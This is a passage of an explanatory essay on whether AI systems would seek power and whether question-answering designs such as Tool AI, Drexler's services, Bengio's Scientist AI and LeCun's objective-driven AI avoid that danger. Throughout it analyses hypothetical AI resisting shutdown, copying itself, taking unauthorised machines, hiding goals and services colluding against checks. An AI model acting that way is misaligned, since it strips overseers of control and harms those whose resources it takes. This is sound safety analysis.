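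The number of options still matters after this training. If the agent can reach 20 final states by staying on, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one has a reward above 0.9, so staying on is again the best choice in most cases. Developers would have to make shutdown even more attractive or lower the rewards of the alternatives together. If training kept every alternative below 0.9, shutdown would be optimal however many there were.

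The theorem remains true in all these cases, which makes it easy to misread. An agent with a reward of 0.9 for being off and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for the other states will always choose to be off. Yet 18 of the 24 ways to assign those four rewards to the states make staying on optimal. The theorem is about the whole set of assignments, so it doesn't establish what an agent with one particular assignment will do.

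Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, so the reward an agent ends up with is not arbitrary. They also say that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Their theorem assumes an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and acts optimally, which real agents rarely do. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. More power is also not always the better choice. In one small environment in the paper, the move that leads to more power is a detour, and under uniform rewards it is optimal with probability only 1/3.

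The assumption of optimality turned out to be the easiest to relax. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider ways of making decisions that range from optimal to random. They find that the tendency to seek power also appears in imperfect agents if changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices and more goals favour keeping options open than giving them up. This result covers more kinds of agent, but it still counts possible goals and does not show which goal training will produce.

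### Thorstad's case against the informal argument

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that people have conflated claims of very different strength. One is that power would help an agent reach its goals, whatever they are. A stronger one is that many agents would pursue power. The conclusion that AI threatens humanity requires the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that they would permanently disempower everyone else if they succeeded.

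Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may reject a useful means because it conflicts with something else the agent values.

Advocates of the stronger claim usually say that training will leave AI systems with the wrong goals. Thorstad considers two ways this could happen. Developers might reward the wrong thing. For example, an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes was rewarded when few looked dry, and it put a bucket over its head. Or the agent might learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

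Thorstad accepts that such errors happen, but he thinks they are far too small to support a prediction of catastrophe. Many of the examples come from very simple systems, while language models understand a great deal about what people want. He tested this with Russell's scenario in which an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to run more drug trials. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do that, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

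That answer is good evidence that the model understands the problem, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do. Tarsney points out that the worry about AI usually includes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal. An agent could know exactly what people want and still pursue something else. Thorstad's reply does refute the scenario in which a machine ruins the world because it takes an instruction too literally.

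### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Thorstad's first objection to the theorem is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop an AI already trying to take over, but not why it would try. He also objects that gaining power, as the theorem defines it, need not be harmful. An agent that wants to save the whales gains power whenever it becomes better able to save them.

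This is right, and it limits how far the theorem supports predictions of catastrophe. But LeCun's prediction that AI will not escape control is broader, and an agent that resists being switched off has partly escaped control, whether or not it seeks anything more.

In his next objection, he imagines that engineers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the logic of the theorem most agents should go there. In the worked example, replacing the one off state with nine would cut the probability that staying on is optimal from 3/4 to 3/12, or 1/4.

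Thorstad sees two possible responses. One is that agents really would enter Dreamland, in which case engineers have an easy way to make them harmless. The other is that an intelligent agent would notice that Dreamland's states are similar and value them about equally. The number of states would then be a poor guide to its behaviour, and this objection applies to the original result too.

This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on counting states, because engineers can divide the same situation into few states or many. It weakens the informal argument less. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can't get any in Dreamland, so it has a reason to stay out however many rooms Dreamland has.

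Thorstad's last objection is that counting the ways an agent's rewards could be rearranged does not show which arrangements are likely. He would help an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Swapping those two values gives a person who enjoys robbing old ladies, but this does not mean that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the arrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. Likewise, most rearrangements of an AI's goals may favour avoiding shutdown even if its training made goals that do so very unlikely.

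Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, had already tried to bring training into the model. They assume that an agent learns some goal, and they consider the training-compatible goal set, which is all the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that wanted the coin would have behaved the same way as one that wanted to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

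Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Rewards for states the agent never visited in training did not affect its behavior during training, so rearranging them produces another goal in the same set. If one of these goals makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could reach and keep returning to makes it prefer to carry on. This is because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly.

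If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. The fraction is at least 3/4 with three states, as in the worked example, and at least 99 per cent with 99.

Krakovna and Kramar's argument answers part of Thorstad's objection, because it rules out every goal that conflicts with what the agent did in training. But it assumes that training picks at random among the remaining goals, which Thorstad would deny. Someone who has learned to be kind to old ladies in one town does not pick a new attitude toward them at random in the next town. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among their simplifying assumptions and ask for research into how likely it is to hold.

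The theorem also requires the new situation to be cut off from everything the agent met in training, including the shutdown state. Training an agent to accept shutdown in many different settings breaks that condition, so the theorem no longer applies. Experiments are then needed to find out how well the training carries over to settings the developer did not think of, and tests of whether models resist shutdown try to measure this.

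### What holds without assumptions about rewards

J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, argues against the thesis more generally in "Instrumental Divergence". According to Thorstad, Gallow shows that under a few constraints on what one may assume about an AI's desires, most agents would share very few instrumental goals. He does find that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But disempowering humanity could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with, and an agent that prefers to keep an option open does not necessarily want to make it as secure as possible.

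Gallow also warns against settling the argument by definition. If "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then of course power is useful to everyone. Tarsney quotes this passage, then looks for a definition that does not refer to the agent's own ends and asks how much it predicts.

Tarsney's setting is more general than a Markov decision process. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives it a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, so it picks the strategy with the highest total when each outcome's value is multiplied by its probability. Tarsney supposes that the agent cares about something but nobody knows what. Any assignment of values to outcomes is possible, and is exactly as likely as the same values in a different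 order.

He then compares positions by the lotteries they offer, using four definitions of power:

| A position gives more power if | How an agent with unknown goals chooses |
| --- | --- |
| It offers every lottery the other position offers, and more | It is more likely to choose the position with more power |
| It extends the other position's range of lotteries in every direction | It is almost certain to choose the position with more power |
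| It offers a copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | It is at least as likely to choose the position with more power, but may be no likelier |
| It extends such a relabelled copy in every direction | It is more likely to choose the position with more power |

The definition in the top row rests on the fact that an agent can always ignore extra options, so having them never makes its best choice worse and, for some goals, makes it better. Survival fits this definition well because it only adds options. A surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. By similar reasoning, Tarsney finds some support for the claims about information and resources, though he calls the case for resources more tenuous, because it treats them as useful for every possible end.

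He also shows that an agent may take risks to gain power. For example, an agent might expect a value of 0.5 from its present position, 0.8 from a more powerful one, and 0 from a failed attempt to reach it. It will make the attempt if the chance of failure is below 37.5 per cent.

These results refute the strongest form of the no-motive argument, which claims that a machine would have no reason to preserve itself without a built-in drive. But real choices usually open some options and close others, and the definitions of power often don't determine which position has more of it. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

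His proof works with any number of outcomes above two. Suppose there are four. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the others is certain to get an outcome it likes in the first position, but has only a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second, so which position gives more power depends on what the agent wants.

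The problem shrinks as the power available to an agent grows. An agent that could bring about any outcome with near certainty could satisfy almost any goal, so nearly every agent in the model would value that position highly. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a real chance of near-absolute power than about one among many strong rivals, where seizing power is risky and means sacrificing some of its other goals. LeCun expects a world of many competing systems. If he is right, the argument has less force because of the balance of power between those systems, not because they lack motives.

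An agent can have even near-absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, which gives all of them complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney does not claim that future AI will have anything like random goals, and he leaves open whether developers will manage to align it.

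Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less about the mathematics than about how much evidence a warning needs. Thorstad wants the argument for catastrophe to be as strong as the policies people base on it. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Both positions are reasonable, but Tarsney's theorems do not establish that probability for any actual system.

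### When the argument applies to a given system

The argument requires a goal that lasts. LeCun was right that a coffee robot has no reason to protect itself after it has delivered the coffee. It has some reason before then, but a short errand leaves little time to gather resources or prepare against interruption. The incentive is stronger if the goal extends beyond a single task, such as keeping a company's profits rising. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, an agent with a discount rate of 0.5 hardly looks ahead, and only states it can reach in a single step count towards their result. A state that takes eleven steps to reach, and where the agent then stays, counts only if the discount rate is above about 0.84.

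*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) bases its prediction of power-seeking on AI having goals that are both broad in scope and contrary to what people intended. Some developers therefore try to build AI without such goals, such as systems designed to answer questions but not act.

The agent also has to plan well enough to find the means to its goal. Turner and colleagues give the example of an environment with two valuable states, each reached by a single action hidden among an astronomical number of useless ones. A perfect planner would head for those states, but a realistic learner would do better to go to a part of the environment it already knows. Reinforcement learning can train an agent to avoid interruption without any planning, but this habit may not extend to situations unlike those in training.

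Finally, the agent has to know that people can switch it off and that it can do something to prevent this. Language models are trained on a lot of text about computers and off switches, so many of them know this in general. A particular agent may not know that a particular script is about to halt it. If it does know, it may also understand that resisting would get it retrained. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that a system with such knowledge and unwanted goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour.

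## Designs for AI that answers but does not act

The argument about instrumental goals applies to systems that have goals and can act on them, so a developer could try to avoid the danger by building AI that only gives answers. Holden Karnofsky's Tool AI, Eric Drexler's AI services and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI all aim at this to some degree. LeCun's objective-driven AI does plan and act, but he also proposes it as a way to keep advanced AI under human direction.

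| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool AI | A goal and some data | Options, with their likely results | The person who reads them |
| AI services | A request for one bounded job | The finished job | Each service, within its job |
| Scientist AI | A question and a possible answer | The probability that the answer is true | Whoever uses the answer |
| Objective-driven AI | A task and a set of guardrails | Actions | The system itself |

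### Tool AI

Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012. He complained that the institute, which was concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, neglected the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps. The program plans routes far better than he can, but it isn't trying to maximise anything in the world. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

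*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky as saying that a tool and an agent both start by using a set of data to calculate which action would maximize some chosen quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it in a form people can follow, along with its probable intermediate results and other actions that score well. Karnofsky also sketched the tool as a short program that turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the best.

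An AI that only answers questions doesn't copy itself or take over machines, because it stops once it has made its report. If the best plan involves copying software onto a thousand computers, the AI displays the plan on a screen, and a person can reject it. Asked to prevent human suffering, it might propose killing everyone or curing all diseases. A person reading both plans would choose the second, whereas an AI that acts on its own plans might carry out the first.

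This protection depends on the reader's ability to see what is wrong with a plan. A driver can judge a route at a glance, but nobody can check every step of a 10,000-step plan, so the reader has to rely on a summary. If step 4,000 uses another company's computers and the summary leaves that out, the reader may approve a plan they would have rejected, even without any intended deception.

Karnofsky's sketch also covers the hardest part, predicting the outcome of every action, in a single line. Anything that can do this well is already a very advanced AI, and the sketch includes no method for training it without giving it goals. Changing the last line from "report" to "execute" would turn the tool into an agent, and companies have commercial reasons to make that change.

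### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* starts from how engineers already develop AI. They build systems for particular tasks, and this work itself consists of tasks that AI can take over one by one. Drexler expects the result to be "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that together can do whatever a single superintelligent agent could, including developing new services.

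A service receives a request and a fixed budget of time and computing power, does the job and delivers the result. To develop a drug, for example, a laboratory might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict which are poisonous and a third to plan tests, with chemists deciding what to make. The service that predicts poisons has no later job to prepare for, so it has little use for extra machines or copies of itself. It also has no reason to keep running after it delivers its result, like LeCun's coffee robot after it delivers the coffee.

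Drexler also wants services to check one another. Two systems could collude to defeat such a check, but developers can make this harder by training them separately, on different data and for different purposes. A person can then compare several independent assessments of a plan without having to trust any one of them.

Bounded services can combine into an unbounded system. Suppose a company connects a planning service, a purchasing service and a monitoring service in a loop that runs for as long as profits can rise. Each service finishes its job in minutes, but the loop has a lasting goal and the means to pursue it. Some single jobs, such as running a company for ten years, also have an end date but are barely bounded in practice. Drexler's proposal refutes the idea that very capable AI has to take the form of one agent with one goal. He doesn't claim that services make agents impossible,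 and people could use advanced services to build an agent.

### A predictor that averages over theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, try to design the predictor that Karnofsky took for granted. Their Scientist AI consists of a world model, which generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. It takes a question X, including any context, and a possible answer Y, and outputs the probability that Y is true given X.

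The inference machine doesn't rely on the single best theory. It averages the predictions of all theories, giving more weight to those that are more probable given the data. Bengio and his colleagues describe this in words, but it can be written as:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D)

Here D is the data, T is a theory, and the sum runs over all theories. The formula assumes that the question is not itself evidence for one theory over another. The weight of each theory comes from Bayes' rule:

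P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · P(T)

P(D | T) is the probability of the data if the theory is true. P(T) is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data. It halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so simpler theories start out more probable.

Suppose a hospital asks whether a software update will bring down its network, and only two theories of the network are worth considering. Theory A is two bits shorter than theory B, so it starts out four times as probable. The data are twice as probable under B, so A gets a weight of 2/3 and B gets 1/3. If the chance of a failure is 1 per cent under A and 40 per cent under B, the weighted average is 14 per cent. A hospital that accepts a risk of up to 5 per cent would hold back the update. If the system used only the more probable theory, it would report a risk of 1 per cent, and the hospital would install the update.

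No computer can go through every theory, so Bengio and his colleagues plan to train a neural network to approximate the average. They would use methods such as GFlowNets, which learn to produce each theory in proportion to its score, so that training doesn't settle on just one. Researchers had tried these methods only on small theories in particular fields, and Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown the methods would work at a much larger scale. The search can also miss a good theory, and if that theory is the only one that predicts a disaster, averaging over the others gives no warning.

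The Scientist AI also handles human writing differently from a language model. When someone writes X, its training data record only that this person wrote X, and the system has to estimate separately whether X is true. For example, its data might include the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but the system should give that claim almost no probability because it conflicts with nearly everything else in the data. Similarly, the system treats a story about a machine that begs for its life as evidence about the author and the genre, whereas a language model learns to continue the story.

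### Why its designers call it non-agentic

Bengio and his colleagues think an AI system needs three things to escape control: intelligence, ways to act in the world, and goals. They want the Scientist AI to be very intelligent, but to have no goals and to act only by outputting probabilities.

The Scientist AI proposal defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program trained to estimate accurately whether photographs show cats has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developers counted mistakes about cats double. The Scientist AI is meant to have no preference because each consistent question has exactly one correct probability, so it can't choose an answer for its effects. It also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to another.

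On this account, the system wouldn't copy itself, gather resources or escape its computer, because it has no reason to prefer a future where it has. This is a stronger safeguard than denying internet access to a system that wants it. But a real network only approximates the correct probability, and the argument doesn't show what kinds of errors the network will make.

People could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, feeding in the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger and propose using another copy of the system as a guardrail that blocks answers likely to cause harm. They add that laws and treaties would also be needed.

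### What LawZero has published

Bengio is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that is developing the Scientist AI. In LawZero's main publication of 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues examine the errors of an imperfect predictor and argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain conditions hold.

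The central condition is that training must never favour a predictor because of what happens after people receive its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. Developers also can't choose between saved versions of a predictor based on how well each performed after release. The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, as long as training doesn't reward it for causing them.

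The design adds a guardrail, separate software that uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would increase the risk of a specified harm. One example is the system reducing people's ability to inspect it or shut it down, such as by copying its weights to an outside server. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the harm happens to the probability that it doesn't. Doubling a small risk adds about 0.7, whether the risk rises from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 or from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer.

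A predictor counts as dangerous if all the answers it gives from behind the guardrail would together increase the risk by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers. Bengio and colleagues prove that:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

Untrained, randomly initialised predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

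The proof is short because it assumes that C exists and then only adds up the groups. The result is reassuring only if both numbers are small, and Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either in practice.

They expect R to be small because serious harm usually takes many mistakes in the same direction. In their example, the predictor is supposed to stop a chatbot from gradually damaging its users' mental health. The harm happens only if the predictor misjudges 100 crucial messages for each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1 per cent chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

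Bengio and his colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, a single bias could cause all the mistakes. A predictor that underestimates the danger of long, friendly conversations might misjudge every one of those messages, so the chance of disaster would be close to the chance that the predictor learns that bias. Bengio and his colleagues reply that such a broad error would usually place the predictor among the less accurate ones. This helps if training ends with an accurate predictor, but it doesn't improve the bound, because R is the worst share at any level of accuracy.

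Small risks can also add up. If a hundred answers each added 0.1 to the log-odds of harm and the effects accumulated, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, even though each answer looked acceptable. Bengio and his colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole series of answers as a separate condition, which developers would have to check or assume.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee. The result covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

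The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to later work. It sets requirements for converting ordinary text into records of who said what, but gives no finished method. Under its rules, most records would show only that somebody said something, although The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the model as built on demonstrably true and false statements.

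LawZero has also published a non-technical overview of the design. Another work on its publication list discusses whether a model could tell from the kind of noise developers add to its computations that it is being trained. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the Scientist AI at scale. LawZero's researchers, the leading developers of an answering system, are also working on extensions that would act.

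### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

An answer can affect the world even if the system that gives it has no goals. Suppose depositors read a forecast of whether their bank will fail. If the forecast is below 20 per cent, they leave their money in the bank, which then has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If it is 20 per cent or higher, they rush to withdraw, and the chance is 90 per cent. A published forecast of either 5 or 90 per cent would therefore be correct. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives, yet that forecast may determine whether the bank survives.

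A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, which undermines the claim that each question has only one correct answer. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking instead about an imagined world in which the system's answer has no effect, for instance because someone deletes it before anyone reads it. That question has a single answer, but it may be the wrong one to publish. Suppose rumours give a bank a 25 per cent chance of failing if no forecast is published, but publishing that figure would cause a run. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have another copy of the system check whether releasing an answer could do harm.

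Their 2026 design handles the problem more directly. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system published each possible number. Separate software then looks for numbers that would prove correct once published and chooses among them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. In the bank example, the system would publish 5 per cent.

For some questions, no forecast stays accurate once people react to it. Suppose a traffic jam has a 10 per cent chance of forming if the forecast is 50 per cent or more, because drivers stay away, and an 80 per cent chance if the forecast is lower. Every forecast then proves wrong, and the software would choose one that misses by as little as possible, just under 50 per cent.

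This is a good answer to the worry about hidden influence, because people can read the rule and change it. But a system that publishes a forecast of 5 per cent because that forecast saves the bank is steering events. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail deliberately takes consequences into account, and they claim only that the predictor behind it has no stake in the outcome. The complete system does have aims, and its safety depends partly on who writes the rules.

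### Whether training for accuracy can produce goals

Critics also argue that accuracy could become a goal. A system aiming to forecast accurately for years to come would do better in a more predictable world, so it might try to make the world more predictable. It would also have a reason to stay in operation.

The Scientist AI's designers have a good reply to the simplest version of this objection. They would train the predictor on a fixed set of data, so changing the future could not improve its score. The reply holds only while developers keep to that rule. If a company repeatedly replaces predictors that customers dislike and builds on those they like, it favours predictors whose answers have effects that please customers. The 2026 paper rules out this kind of selection, but a business might find it hard to avoid.

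A harder version of the objection is that training keeps whatever predicts well, and a network with a hidden goal might predict well, at least until it had a chance to act on that goal. In 2025, Bengio and his colleagues replied that hidden goals make a theory longer, and ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable before any data is considered. They added that planning a takeover would use computing power that the system needs for its predictions.

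This argument is persuasive for the theories in the world model, where shorter descriptions get more weight. It is weaker for the neural network that approximates the answers, because training doesn't pick the network with the shortest description. To predict people well, the network must be able to model their planning and deception, and it might take few additional changes for the network to use that ability for its own ends.

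The 2026 paper tries to state precisely the requirement that a predictor have no stake in the future. It considers swaps between possible futures that seemed equally likely beforehand, and requires training to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one example, a number moves left or right along a line at each step, and the published forecasts influence which way it goes. A predictor that treats left and right alike can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still steer the number to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is. Bengio and colleagues point out that the requirement excludes many goals but not all.

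They would also make the system state the reasons behind its answers in plain language and estimate the probability of each reason. A hidden plan should then either appear among the reasons or make them inconsistent. But a network might have knowledge that it can't express in words, a problem they concede they have only partly solved.

Experiments could at least refute the argument. Researchers could train many predictors from different starting points, group them by accuracy and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R is not small, though a search that found none might have missed some. It is not yet clear how rare hidden goals would be in these designs, but there are good reasons to expect fewer than in a language model trained by reinforcement learning, because the designs do not imitate human drives and are not rewarded for results.

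### Objective-driven AI

LeCun's design relies on a different safeguard. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the design's central planning method. The system has a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an imagined action. Given a target, the system searches for a series of actions that the model predicts will reach it. LeCun says a pure language model does no such search.

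In objective-driven AI, the system also predicts how far each plan would break its guardrails, and adds this to the cost of the task:

Total cost of a plan = task cost + guardrail costs

The system then carries out the plan with the lowest total score. It can copy itself, take over machines or leave its computer if it has the means, so its safety depends on how plans are scored. If a job would finish sooner with two copies running, making a copy is the better plan unless a guardrail gives it a higher score than working alone.

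Suppose the system has to finish a long calculation. Plan X uses only the machines allotted to it and takes 10 hours. Plan Y takes 6 hours because it also uses machines outside that allotment. If each hour adds a penalty of 1 and there is no guardrail, the system chooses Y.

Now suppose the developers add a guardrail that imposes a penalty of 5 for using any machine on a list of forbidden ones. If the outside machines are on the list, Y's total rises from 6 to 11, and the system chooses X, whose total is 10. If the developers left them off, Y's total stays at 6, and the system chooses Y. The system follows its design in both cases, and it takes the outside machines only because the developers set no penalty for using them.

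A complete list wouldn't be enough if the penalty were too small. A plan that used more of the forbidden machines and finished in 4 hours would have a total of 9 with the penalty included, which is still lower than X's total. The developers would have to make the penalty larger than any possible saving from breaking the rule, or forbid such plans outright.

They could also reverse the list and penalize the system for using any machine outside its allotment. If they forgot to list a machine, the system would then be slower rather than less safe. But the rule would still have to cover indirect routes, such as using an allotted machine to persuade a person to run the job elsewhere.

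The guardrail also depends on what the world model represents. LeCun wants the model to leave out details it can't predict, as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. If the model also left out who owns each machine, it would represent using a stranger's computer the same way as using an allotted one, and the guardrail would not penalize the unauthorized use.

In a doubtful case, the Scientist AI would estimate a probability. If it estimated a 30 per cent chance that a machine belonged to someone else, a guardrail that allowed at most a 5 per cent risk of trespass would reject a plan to use that machine, even if nobody had put it on a list. LeCun could use such estimates to set his guardrail costs. Someone would still have to decide what counts as trespass, and the estimate would have to be accurate.

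LeCun told Manyika that people will remain the boss of such systems because people will tell the systems what to work on. But in the example, the system chose whose machines to use for the calculation its boss had assigned.

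## Why people turn tools into agents

Limiting a system to answering questions is a safeguard only while its users keep that limit, and removing it takes very little work. Suppose an administrator asks a model which command will free up space on a full server. She reads the command it writes, runs it, and types in the result with her next question. A short program, serving as a harness, could run the commands and return the results in a loop until the model reports that the job is done. The model's weights are the same, and it still only answers a question at each step, but nobody checks its commands before they run on the server.

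The program could also ask her to approve each command before running it. That would keep most of the protection a tool offers if she reads what she approves, but she could remove this step as easily as she added it.

### What approval costs

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects people to keep removing it. His first reason is economic, and it rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

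Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of total time taken by the part that improves, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If a person causes half the delay in a trading system's decisions, then p is 1/2 for the software, and even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed.

Suppose the administrator's job takes 200 commands. The machine needs 10 minutes to run them all, and she needs 15 seconds to approve each one, which brings the total to 60 minutes. Without her approvals, the job would run six times as fast. Now suppose a new model cuts the machine's share to 1 minute. The job still takes 51 minutes with her approvals, but would run 51 times as fast without them. The speedup from removing the person grows as the AI gets faster, even though the person is no slower.

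Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the research tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to limit progress. AI systems are also handling longer tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites the testing organisation METR, which found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

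Gwern also argues that the person's checks become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. Chess is a favourable case for his argument, because the programs are designed to do exactly what the player wants and a blunder loses only a game. In other work, an administrator who judges individual commands poorly may still be the only one who notices that the job has reached another company's server.

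A tool AI might recommend that its user turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, describes a user who asks an AI for the best plan within their means. The AI is one of those means, and an unusually effective one, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out. An AI with no ambition could recommend this just by answering the question accurately.

### Choosing what to learn

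Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to compute and what to learn from gets more out of the same effort. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a component fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If it can choose each temperature, it can test the middle of the range, discard the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeat. Ten tests are then enough, because ten halvings narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original size.

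His best-known example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top players at Go. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which brought it to the level of a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that appeared in none of those games. Experts also avoid the worst mistakes, so a system trained only on a fixed collection of their behaviour has no examples of those mistakes and may fail badly as soon as something unusual happens.

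Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent should perform at least as well as a tool, if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can always decline to act and just answer, so it can do anything a tool can do and sometimes more.

Gwern uses the word "action" too broadly. Many of his examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine more closely or how fast to adjust the weights during training. A system can make all of these choices and still only print an answer. AlphaGo's self-play took place inside a simulated game. These examples show that making choices helps a system learn, but not that the finished product needs access to a bank account or a command line.

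Language models gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text that they did not select, which counts against the claim that a system must act in order to become capable. But the text contained many examples of people making and carrying out plans, and Gwern notes how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after this training alone. A developer can therefore get a capable model without training an agent, and then turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop.

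The second reason matters most for designs such as LawZero's Scientist AI, which rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. If Gwern is right, such a system will fall behind rivals that learn from the results of their actions, and its developers will have to persuade customers to accept a weaker product for the sake of safety. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, goes further and claims that AI systems tend to become more agent-like as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers intend it. The page also gives a simpler explanation, that laboratories are trying to build agents because their users want them.

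### How many agents people now use

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. The survey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a job on their own. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22 per cent.

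A company can be "scaling" agents in one department without running the whole business on them. In IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12 per cent of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing. Only 37 per cent of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before. The survey didn't measure how closely people supervise the agents.

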